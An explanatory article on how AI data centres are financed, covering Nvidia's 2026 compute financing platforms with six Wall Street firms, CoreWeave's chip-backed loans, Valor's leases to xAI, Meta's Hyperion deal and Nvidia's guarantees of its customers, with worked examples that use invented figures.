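# Nvidia's $500 billion AI financing partnerships with six Wall Street firms

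## Who pays for AI data centres

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up independent pools of capital, called compute financing platforms, that would lend against Nvidia computing equipment, or own it and lease it out. Together the platforms are meant to raise more than $500 billion in outside capital over time.

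### What a data centre costs

An AI data centre houses thousands of specialised chips that work together to train AI models or answer users' requests. Whoever builds one must pay for the site and the compute. The site includes the land, the power supply and the building, which the industry calls the shell. Compute means the AI chips and the servers, networking and software that make them usable.

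The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, that Nvidia could sell about $40 billion of equipment for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the generation it had begun shipping that month. The figure was $25 billion for the previous generation, Blackwell, and $18 billion for Hopper before that. Some of the rise comes from Nvidia selling more of what goes into the racks, since the Vera Rubin figure includes general-purpose processors, networking gear and a second type of AI chip. The $40 billion therefore covers only the computing equipment, for a customer who buys everything it can from Nvidia, and excludes the cost of the site.

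The site also lasts longer than the equipment in it. Kress said a campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, could go through several generations of equipment over 20 years. A lender against the site can fall back on the land and power connection for decades. The August platforms finance the chips, which are shorter-lived collateral because Nvidia releases better ones every couple of years.

### A leased aircraft

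Airlines have long flown aircraft they don't own. An example of such a deal, with invented numbers, illustrates most of the finance needed here.

Suppose an airline wants a $100 million aircraft but does not have the money. A leasing firm creates a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up only to own this aircraft and owe the debt raised against it. Investors put in $20 million as equity, which makes them the owners. They keep whatever remains after the lenders are paid, and they are the first to lose money. Lenders provide the other $80 million as debt at 6% interest. The SPV buys the aircraft and leases it to the airline for $11 million a year for ten years. In a data centre deal, the airline's counterpart is called the offtaker, the customer that contracts to use the data centre and pay for it.

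Leaving tax and running costs aside, about $8.6 million of each year's rent goes to the lenders, which covers interest and reduces the loan from $80 million to $30 million by the end of the tenth year. The owners get the other $2.4 million. Repayment of the last $30 million depends on the residual value, which is what the aircraft is worth when the lease ends. If it sells for $40 million, the lenders get their $30 million and the owners keep $10 million. If it sells for $20 million, the owners get nothing from the sale and the lenders are $10 million short, even though the airline made every payment.

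The airline might also go bust. If it stops paying after three years, the SPV will still owe about $68 million. The aircraft is the lenders' collateral, so they can take it and either sell it or rent it to another airline. Creditors of the leasing firm's other businesses have no claim on it, because the SPV keeps it separate. But airlines tend to fail when few people are flying and other airlines do not want more aircraft, so this kind of collateral can lose much of its value just when the lenders need it.

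Lenders who worry about not being repaid may ask a financially stronger company for a guarantee, or backstop, which is a promise to pay if another party does not. If the aircraft's manufacturer guaranteed all the rent, it could owe at most $110 million. This is its maximum gross exposure. Its expected loss would be much smaller, because the airline will probably pay, and another airline might take over the aircraft if it does not. The manufacturer could instead offer residual-value support, a promise to cover part of the shortfall if the aircraft is worth less than an agreed sum at the end of the lease. Both promises help the manufacturer sell aircraft, so they are forms of vendor financing, in which a seller lends to its customers, or supports their borrowing, so that they can buy its products.

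The interest rate lenders charge depends heavily on the credit rating, a grade that agencies such as S&P and Moody's give a borrower or a particular debt based on how likely repayment is. A rating of at least BBB- from S&P or Baa3 from Moody's counts as investment grade, which many insurers and pension funds require. A new SPV has no credit record, so the rating of its debt depends largely on the offtaker and any guarantor. A weak airline with a strong guarantor can therefore borrow on better terms than it could get alone.

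The $80 million could come from a bank, or from investors who buy bonds on the public market. If investment funds and insurers make the loan instead, it is called private credit. Several of the six firms that signed with Nvidia are among the most prominent private credit firms.

### Three groups of buyers

Like strong airlines buying aircraft, the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) have large, established businesses and can pay for much of their equipment out of current income or borrow cheaply for the rest. On the August call, Kress said that the top five's capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived things such as buildings and machines, would be nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure has held up. At the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*,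 put the plans of five technology giants at up to $828 billion.

For four of the companies Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled what each expected to spend in 2026, as of January and again as of October:

| Company | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
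| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Together | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter alone the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Their total for 2026 will be nearly three times their 2024 total, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. These sums cover all capital expenditure, including Amazon's warehouses, so they somewhat overstate the spending on AI. The $500 billion that the platforms hope to raise over several years is less than 40% of what Kress expected five companies to spend in 2027. The spending is a strain even for companies of this size, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it was reducing their cash flow.

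Kress said that AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models, were outgrowing what they could finance on their own. By this account, they have plenty of customers but lack the investment-grade credit and decades-long contracts that infrastructure lenders look for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute, by Nvidia's count. At $25 billion to $40 billion a gigawatt, that is $300 billion to $480 billion of equipment for one young company, excluding the cost of sites.

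Equity has filled part of the gap. Kress told investors that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that roughly 70% of such money is spent on compute. But that money is spread across all AI start-ups, and equity investors expect much higher returns than lenders do. A lab that can borrow against its equipment, or rent equipment from a company that has done so, gives up less ownership.

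Kress concluded that compute is the only thing holding the labs back, a view that suits Nvidia because it sells compute. A lender could argue that a few years of very fast growth are weak evidence of a lab's revenue in the eighth year of a loan. On this view, the labs' weak credit reasonably reflects real uncertainty about whether they will be able to pay, rather than a problem of youth that clever financing can fix. The labs' current sales cannot show which view is closer to the truth, and the answer matters a great deal to whoever ends up holding the debt.

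Neoclouds are younger cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, that mainly rent out AI chips. Their customers include labs, smaller start-ups, ordinary businesses, governments, and hyperscalers that have run short of their own capacity. Nvidia expects neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. At the Blackwell price, the extra 5 gigawatts would require about $125 billion of Nvidia equipment.

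Neoclouds have difficulty getting credit because lenders to a data centre typically want a single customer to commit to the whole site for a long period. A neocloud may have plenty of customers but none that will do this. It can lease the entire site to one big tenant and give up its other business there, or find someone else to guarantee a minimum income. Tunguz (2026) writes in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that neoclouds have far smaller cash flows than the hyperscalers and rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to grow. Nvidia has already begun to guarantee part of the income at some sites. It also supports some of the AI labs directly, and Kress expected those labs to bring in roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year.

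### Nvidia's sales by customer

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of it (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Kress presented the results as both finance chief and interim chief executive because Jensen Huang, the co-founder who had led Nvidia for decades, had resigned (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

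Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue in two lines. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, up 71% on the year, according to Tunguz, who took the numbers from Kress's written commentary. "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise", which includes the neoclouds, accounted for $47.5 billion and had nearly tripled. In the previous quarter, the two lines were $48.7 billion and $40.3 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), so the non-hyperscalers' share slipped from 45.3% to 44.1%, too small a change over one quarter to establish a trend.

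The two lines give only a rough count of strong and weak borrowers, because AI labs have no line of their own. When a lab rents from Microsoft, the chips count as hyperscaler sales, and when it rents from CoreWeave, they count under the other line. Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, had for instance gained more Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, according to Nvidia's results announcement, which TechPowerUp reprinted in *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

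Hyperscalers also rent computing capacity from outside suppliers. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because of what Fitzgerald quotes as delayed "third party capacity deliveries". A chip counted as non-hyperscaler may therefore well be rented to a hyperscaler such as Microsoft.

A small part of that second revenue line comes from businesses that buy equipment for their own premises. By Nvidia's figures, carmakers and their suppliers bought $8 billion of equipment in the twelve months to July, while finance, manufacturing and health care together bought $7 billion. The whole line brought in $40.3 billion in a single quarter. Most of the rest probably comes from neoclouds, including the regional ones that governments tend to buy through.

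Tunguz points out that Nvidia has a reason to help the neoclouds because, unlike Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, they are not designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Kress expects sales outside the hyperscalers to make up about half of Nvidia's data-centre business. For that to happen, many companies that cannot borrow cheaply will have to obtain very expensive machines.

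## 2023 to early 2026: lenders accept AI chips as collateral

CoreWeave was one such company in 2023. It needed thousands of Nvidia chips to serve the customers it had signed, and it had little else to offer a lender as security. Lenders had reason to be wary, because nobody knew what a large batch of used AI chips would sell for after four years. Aircraft, by comparison, fly for decades and have an established second-hand market.

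In August 2023 CoreWeave arranged to borrow $2.3 billion against its chips from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. (Blackstone signed a partnership with Nvidia three years later.) The lenders charged more than nine percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. In March 2026 CoreWeave got a loan nearly four times as large at 2.25 points above the benchmark. Much of the difference came from who had promised to rent the chips; the chips' useful life had not increased.

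### How CoreWeave borrows

CoreWeave uses delayed-draw term loans. The lenders commit to a total at the start, and the borrower takes the money in stages and repays it by a fixed date. This suits a company whose servers arrive over many months, because it avoids paying interest on cash it can't yet spend. On a $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave closed in August 2026, it could draw money until December and owed a fee of 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

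A typical loan starts when a customer agrees to rent computing capacity from CoreWeave for several years. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary, such as CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, which it used for a loan in May 2026. The subsidiary borrows the money and buys the equipment. The customer's payments cover the running costs and the debt, and CoreWeave keeps what is left. The lenders have a claim on both the chips and the customer's contract. The contract is worth more than the chips while the customer is paying, and the chips matter mainly if the payments stop.

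CoreWeave owns the subsidiary, so it takes the first losses. How much more it could lose depends on the loan's terms. CoreWeave described its March 2026 loan as non-recourse, meaning the lenders can claim the assets backing the loan but not the company's other assets.

An airline flies its leased aircraft itself, but CoreWeave's customers expect CoreWeave to keep the machines running. A loan can therefore go wrong even if the customer has the money and intends to pay, because it will not want to pay for servers that arrive late or do not work. That is probably why CoreWeave could at first draw only about $7.5 billion of its $8.5 billion March loan. The rest was to become available as the assets "stabilize", according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*.

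### The price of a chip-backed loan

Lenders usually set the interest rate on these loans as a margin over the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a US benchmark for the cost of borrowing cash overnight. Each percentage point of margin costs the borrower $10 million a year for every $1 billion it has drawn.

After the 2023 loan, CoreWeave arranged a $7.5 billion loan in May 2024, again led by Blackstone, and a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025 to buy equipment for OpenAI. The interest margin on the 2025 loan was down to four percentage points. OpenAI was a fast-growing start-up with large losses, so the customer's financial strength cannot explain the drop. Lenders had become more comfortable with the chips or with CoreWeave, which was by then a much larger, publicly traded company.

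The March 2026 loan was the first of its kind to get an investment-grade rating. Moody's rated it A3, three steps above the minimum, and the rating agency DBRS rated it A (low). Lenders could choose between a margin of 2.25 percentage points and a fixed rate of about 5.9%. CoreWeave credited growing confidence in its business model and its ability to deliver. But Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the loan was also backed by Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the amount borrowed. CoreWeave has to spend some of that money on power, buildings and staff, but Meta can almost certainly afford the contracts.

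CoreWeave's next two loans help to separate its own credit from Meta's:

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Margin over SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Customers | Meta | Two large companies below investment grade | Customers on shorter contracts |
| Length of contracts | As long as the loan | As long as the loan | About three years, for a five-year loan |

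The same company borrowed against the same sort of equipment three times in about five months, and the margin doubled once Meta was no longer the customer. The investment-grade rating in March therefore mostly reflected Meta's creditworthiness. The May loan, at 4.5 points, cost slightly more than the one for OpenAI ten months earlier, so borrowing costs for chips rented to less creditworthy customers had stopped falling by mid-2025.

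The May loan widened the group of lenders. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), an announcement by CoreWeave's law firm, called it the first publicly syndicated loan of this type. In a public syndication, banks offer pieces of a loan to many investors, who can later sell them to one another. Investors wanted more of the loan than was available, and CoreWeave cut the margin by half a point from the level first discussed.

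### Lending beyond the customer's contract

CoreWeave's August 2026 loan ran for about five years, but the customers' contracts averaged about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). In CoreWeave's earlier loans of this kind, the contracts had lasted at least until the debt was due.

By a rough calculation, that leaves about 45% of the loan uncovered. In March, lenders had treated a margin of 2.25 points over the benchmark rate and a fixed rate of 5.9% as alternatives, which suggests a benchmark of around 3.65%. On that basis, the August loan costs a little over 9% a year. A borrower that repays $100 million at 9% in five equal annual instalments still owes about $45 million after the third. The lenders may have negotiated faster repayment in the early years, which would lower the figure. The borrower must repay the remainder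 from rental contracts that customers have not yet signed, for chips that will be three years old by then.

CoreWeave may renew the original contracts or rent the capacity to someone else, as long as it meets criteria in the loan agreement. The company said the change would let it serve more kinds of customers, including large businesses that prefer shorter commitments. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, two steps below investment grade, and Fitch rated it BB+, one step below.

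Kirkland & Ellis took the loan as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for AI chips. The lenders wanted a percentage point more than in May, which suggests their confidence was limited, though credit conditions may also have changed over the summer. Nvidia's promise to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell also gave them some reassurance. Even so, this loan depended more on the chips themselves than any of CoreWeave's other loans in 2026 did. News of it appeared on 11 August, a day after Nvidia announced its agreements with the six firms.

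### Valor's leases to xAI

CoreWeave owns the chips it operates, but xAI, the AI lab founded by Elon Musk, rents many of its chips from Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Press reports in October 2025 described a plan to raise $20 billion for a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre in Memphis, and lease them to the lab for five years. The plan called for about $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt secured on the chips and not on xAI's other assets, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest $2bn in xAI*.

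The money was raised in smaller amounts. Apollo (2026) announced in January that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for a $5.4 billion purchase of equipment by the Valor fund. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* summarizes a February financing with the same totals, $3.5 billion in debt and $1.9 billion in equity. These were almost certainly two separate purchases. The February borrower has a "2" in its name. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI that month, and its *DRS/A #1*, a draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, lists two Valor leases. Together the purchases come to $10.8 billion, a little over half of the original plan.

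xAI added a third lease in April, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, put the total payments under all three at close to $20 billion. It is easy to confuse this with the $20 billion in the original plan. The earlier figure was money to be raised for buying chips. The later one is rent, which includes the lenders' interest and the owners' profit.

Apollo lends the money, and the chips belong to SPVs owned by the Valor fund, whose investors include Nvidia. Apollo called Nvidia an "anchor Limited Partner", meaning a large early investor that does not manage the fund. Neither company published the size of Nvidia's stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia backs $20 billion xAI chip deal* cited a Bloomberg report that it could be up to $2 billion, which would be more than a quarter of the planned equity. As a part-owner, Nvidia would be among the first to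 lose money if the chips it had sold to the fund were worth too little.

The second lease shows how lenders and owners share the risk. SpaceX's subsidiary is to pay $6.63 billion over the lease for equipment that apparently cost $5.4 billion. It is a triple-net lease, so the tenant also pays for tax, insurance and maintenance. The debt carries 7.375% interest and is due in February 2031, around when the lease ends. If the SPV repays it in five equal annual instalments, the lenders will receive a total of about $4.3 billion. That leaves $2.3 billion for the owners, who put in $1.9 billion. If they receive it evenly over the lease, they earn about 7% a year before the fund's costs, plus whatever the chips are worth in 2031.

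In the aircraft example, the lenders needed the plane to sell for at least $30 million at the end. Here the rent alone repays them if it arrives in full, and the owners bear the risk of the chips' value in 2031. But if the rent stopped after two years, the SPV would still owe about $2.2 billion, roughly 40% of what the chips had cost. The lenders may have more protection than this because the rent seems to be front-loaded. SpaceX's subsidiaries paid Valor $885 million in 2025 and another $857 million in January and February 2026, far more than an even spread over five years would require.

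SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries also guarantees the rent, so the lenders could turn to the guarantor before they had to sell any chips. Apollo's summary links the debt's investment-grade rating to that guarantee. xAI's own secured notes paid 12.5%, according to Roytburg, about five percentage points more than the debt on the leased chips. Much of that difference must come from the guarantee rather than the chips.

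SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's public prospectus, so the rent had to come from the company's other income or from new investors. That may be changing, because Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at its two Memphis data centres. This is $15 billion a year, while the first two Valor leases cost about $2.7 billion a year on average. But either side can cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice, so it is weak support for a five-year debt.

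SpaceX records the leases as debt, under the accounting rules for a "failed sale leaseback". In such a deal, the lessee never gave up control of the equipment, so the lessor counts as a lender. Roytburg inferred that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, had insisted on this treatment, and reported that the balance sheet included about $9 billion of such debt. SpaceX's accounts for the end of 2025, when only the first lease was in place, showed about $4.5 billion of debt owed to related parties.

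Valor counts as a related party because its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX stated in its prospectus that its standard dealings with Tesla were on terms no worse than unrelated parties would get. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, pointed out to Roytburg that SpaceX made no such statement about the Valor leases. The rent may be fair, but it is poor evidence of what an unconnected tenant would pay for the same chips. The rate Apollo charged is more informative, though it mainly reflects what lenders think of SpaceX.

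### Meta's Hyperion campus

The financing of Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is a larger deal with a stronger tenant. The roughly $27 billion covers buildings and power, cooling and connectivity, but not chips, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025). Meta wanted a much shorter lease than investors normally accept, and persuaded them by guaranteeing part of the property's value. Lenders that take chips as collateral have a similar problem when the customer's contract ends before the debt matures.

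The campus belongs to a joint venture set up in October 2025. Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised the bank arranging the securities sale, announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Blue Owl's funds put in $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings and received a one-off payment of $3 billion in return, according to Converge Digest's *Meta and Blue Owl Form $27B JV for Hyperion AI Data Center*.

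Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling debt to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors. According to Milbank, Blue Owl's funds sold the securities and then invested the proceeds in the joint venture. The borrower is therefore on Blue Owl's side of the deal, although Meta's rent repays the debt.

Meta agreed to lease the whole campus for four years once construction is complete, with options to extend. Leases to hyperscalers typically run at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow. Meta said the short lease gave it flexibility. A short lease can also make Meta's balance sheet look better, since accounting rules generally require a tenant to record only the rent it is reasonably certain to pay.

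A four-year lease alone would leave investors with a very large, specialised property if Meta left. Meta therefore added a residual-value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If it ends a lease or does not renew, and certain other conditions are met, it must make a capped payment based on the campus's value at that time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta leaves after eight years, when the guaranteed value is $20 billion and the campus is worth $11 billion. If the guarantee is capped at $6 billion, Meta pays that much of the $9 billion shortfall, and the joint venture's owners are the first to absorb the remaining $3 billion. Meta holds a fifth of the equity, so most of this loss falls on Blue Owl's funds. The bondholders lose money only if the loss is more than those funds' own investors can absorb. Without the guarantee, the owners and bondholders would have absorbed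 the whole $9 billion.

The campus, like a failed airline's aircraft, would probably come back to its owners when few others wanted it. Investors could accept this because Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could still be expected to pay what it had promised. A company could make the same sort of promise about chips, but it would be worth less if that company's income depended on demand for AI.

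### Default and recovery

By mid-2026, a borrower with a strong customer or guarantor could get investment-grade debt secured by chips. Borrowers with weaker customers could also get large loans at a higher cost, and some of those loans had become tradable. But none of the deals described here had gone through a default. CoreWeave's first loan was less than three years old, and demand for AI chips had been strong for almost all of that time. Lenders had learned a good deal about whether customers paid, but they still knew very little about how much they could recover after a default.

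The easiest case would be a single customer failing while CoreWeave stayed in business. CoreWeave could rent the machines to somebody else, and might even get a better price if capacity were as short as it was in 2026. If many customers failed together, CoreWeave would have to accept much lower rents, and the lenders on the August 2026 loan would be in a worse position than those who had lent against Meta's contracts.

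If CoreWeave itself failed, lenders would need to find another company to run the equipment before customers left. They could keep the chips in place only if the building's owner and power supplier cooperated. Moving the chips would be harder than flying a repossessed aircraft to a new airline, because lenders would need another site with enough spare electricity and suitable cooling, and such sites are scarce when the market is good.

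The amount of equipment is a further difficulty. At Nvidia's price for the Blackwell generation, $8.5 billion buys about a third of a gigawatt. A lender selling that much at once would compete with Nvidia's newer chips, and perhaps with other lenders in the same position. Rating agencies can judge aircraft debt by decades of airline failures and what lenders recovered in each. For AI chips, they had to rely on assumptions about resale prices and future rents that no forced sale of this size had yet tested.

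## September 2025 to July 2026: Nvidia invests in and guarantees its customers

A neocloud or AI lab without a customer as financially strong as Meta could still borrow on good terms if a strong company guaranteed its payments. Nvidia could afford to give such guarantees, having made a profit of $59.7 billion in the three months to July 2026, and the guarantees helped it sell equipment. By then it was supporting its customers in five main ways. Most of the sums below come from Nvidia's quarterly report (2026) for the period to 26 July, but the CoreWeave figure dates from September 2025.

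| Form of support | Amount | Nvidia loses money if |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies | $99 billion, plus $25 billion promised | The shares fall in value |
| Agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity | $6.3 billion | CoreWeave cannot find enough customers |
| Newer capacity commitments to neoclouds | $36 billion | The neoclouds cannot find enough customers |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia signed for others | $20 billion | Nobody takes over the leases |
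| Guarantees of neoclouds' data-centre leases | $3.5 billion | A neocloud stops paying its landlord |

The first row covers all of Nvidia's shareholdings, and not only those in its customers.

### The investment in OpenAI

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a usually non-binding statement of what two parties hope to agree. OpenAI was to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, starting in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025).

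That works out at $10 billion a gigawatt. Kress later put a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment at $40 billion, so Nvidia's money would have covered about a quarter of each purchase. OpenAI would have had to pay for the rest and for the site. Investing in stages protected Nvidia, because if OpenAI had built only three gigawatts, Nvidia would have invested only about $30 billion.

The companies expected to settle the details within weeks, but in early December Kress said that they still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people at Nvidia raised concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Huang, then chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", that OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest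 up to that much, and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Fortune, 2026).

Nvidia did invest in OpenAI, on a smaller scale. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (27 February 2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $30 billion from Nvidia, $30 billion from SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's $30 billion bought roughly 3.5% of the company. OpenAI also said it would use five gigawatts of capacity on Vera Rubin systems, three for answering users' requests and two for training models. It did not say that Nvidia's investment depended on how much of this capacity it deployed.

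Nvidia cannot have paid the whole sum at once. Between late January and late April, it invested a total of $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, according to its report for that quarter. It had committed to invest another $27 billion and expected to pay most of that by January 2027.

In March Huang said that investing the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", because OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public, possibly by the end of the year (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026)). The explanation is plausible, since a listing would give OpenAI other sources of equity, but it does not rule out the doubts the Journal had reported. Less than a third of the $100 billion had become an actual investment. The $500 billion that Nvidia announced in August also rests on preliminary agreements.

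### Stakes in other labs, neoclouds and funds

On Nvidia's August earnings call, Kress said the company had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs. If that includes the full $30 billion for OpenAI, about $20 billion went to others. One was Anthropic, and Nvidia listed their partnership among the highlights of its results for the quarter to January 2026. Another was Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that Nvidia made a "substantial" investment in the start-up in July.

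Nvidia's investments had grown quickly. In the year to January 2026 it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. It invested more than that in the next three months. Its purchases, including shares in listed companies, came to $42.4 billion in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025.

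An equity investment can help a customer borrow, but it gives lenders less protection than a guarantee. If a neocloud spends Nvidia's investment and then fails, its lenders cannot collect the unpaid debt from Nvidia.

Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shares in other companies in the six months to July, about a sixth of its profit before tax. Most of these gains were unrealised, meaning that Nvidia still held the shares. It values its stakes in private companies at what it paid, and adjusts that value when a later deal, such as a new funding round, sets a different price. A fall in the value of AI companies would reverse some of the gains, probably when neoclouds were also having trouble finding customers.

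Nvidia had begun to invest in the financiers as well as the buyers. Its main stakes in infrastructure funds and similar firms rose from $1.0 billion in April to $3.3 billion in July. Its stake in the Valor fund was an earlier example.

### Buying CoreWeave's unsold capacity

In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia, already a shareholder, had agreed that until 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers did not use. CoreWeave put the agreement's initial value at $6.3 billion. The agreement built on an April 2023 contract, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

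Nvidia said that large data centres take a long time to build, and that the agreement would ensure enough capacity when customers needed it. A neocloud that waits for firm orders will build too late. Nvidia took on some of the risk of building early, which is that the neocloud may have to make loan payments on idle machines.

The $6.3 billion agreement offered modest protection for a company of CoreWeave's size. Spread evenly, it comes to roughly $1 billion a year, while CoreWeave arranged $14.2 billion of loans in March, May and August 2026 alone. The agreement could cover a gap between customers, but not the loss of most of them.

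### Guarantees of data-centre leases

Neoclouds often rent their data centers. The landlord must pay for the land, the power supply and the building shell before collecting any rent, so it wants a tenant it can rely on to pay. A young neocloud may therefore fail to get a site even if it can pay for the chips.

In the year to January 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay the rent of some neoclouds if they defaulted. Its maximum gross exposure was $3.5 billion, which falls as the neoclouds pay their landlords over five to seven years. The neoclouds also placed $712 million in escrow, about a fifth of that exposure, from which Nvidia can recover some of its losses. After a default, Nvidia could take over the lease and either use the building or sublet it.

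In return, Nvidia received warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price for some years. They become valuable if the neocloud's share price rises. If the neocloud fails, the warrants are worthless and Nvidia has to pay the rent.

By July 2026 Nvidia had also signed some leases itself, intending to pass them on. The leases total $20 billion, last about 15 years, and should start between 2027 and early 2029. Signing them lets Nvidia secure a site before the eventual user is ready, or before a landlord would accept that user as a tenant. It is also riskier than a guarantee, because Nvidia owes the rent from the start unless it finds somebody to take over the lease.

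### Guaranteeing a neocloud's revenue

In the quarter from May to July 2026, Nvidia introduced a broader version of the CoreWeave arrangement for selected neoclouds. Nvidia agrees, usually for six years, to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it. The neocloud borrows against this promise and buys Nvidia equipment. If the capacity brings in more than the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia takes part of the excess.

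Suppose, with invented figures, that a neocloud wants $1 billion of Nvidia equipment. It has $500 million and needs to borrow the rest. It expects $350 million a year in revenue when the machines are fully rented, and $50 million a year in running costs. But its customers are start-ups that will sign for only a year or two, so no lender will rely on their contracts for long.

Nvidia guarantees $160 million of revenue a year for six years. After running costs, that leaves $110 million. A six-year loan of $500 million at 7% costs about $105 million a year to repay in equal instalments, so the guaranteed revenue is just enough. The lenders agree to the loan, and Nvidia is to receive 20% of any revenue above $160 million. The table gives three possible outcomes, in millions of dollars a year:

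| | Fully rented | Few customers | No customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from customers | 350 | 100 | 0 |
| Payment from Nvidia | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| Running costs | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Loan payments | −105 | −105 | −105 |
| Nvidia's share of revenue | −38 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for the neocloud | 157 | 5 | 5 |

The lenders receive their money in all three cases. Without Nvidia, the neocloud would be $55 million a year short in the second case and $155 million short in the third. Its owners still have a strong reason to look for customers, because they would never recover their $500 million investment at $5 million a year.

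The lenders still depend on the neocloud to build the data centre and keep it working, since Nvidia would presumably not pay for machines that never ran. They also depend on Nvidia's ability to pay for six years. But they do not have to predict how much start-ups will pay for computing capacity in 2031, which is the hardest part of judging such a loan.

The real agreements also favour the neocloud by letting it stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price. Nvidia will therefore tend to get the capacity when nobody else wants it at the guaranteed rate. Nvidia's remaining commitment falls if it or another customer uses the capacity.

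According to an analysis of the model by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in *Nvidia's Next Move?* (Patrizio, 2026), most large clusters of AI chips had relied on five-year commitments from a big cloud company or an AI lab, which left little room for start-ups that wanted shorter contracts. With a guaranteed minimum, a neocloud can accept customers for one to three years. In August 2026 CoreWeave had to pay a higher margin on a loan backed by similarly short contracts.

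### What Kress meant by being paid twice

Kress said on the August call that under this model "we get paid twice", first for the hardware and then through a share of the rental revenue. In the example, Nvidia receives $1 billion for the equipment and, if everything goes well, another $38 million a year, or $228 million over six years. Kress expected the revenue share to bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term, while Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter she was reporting was $96 billion.

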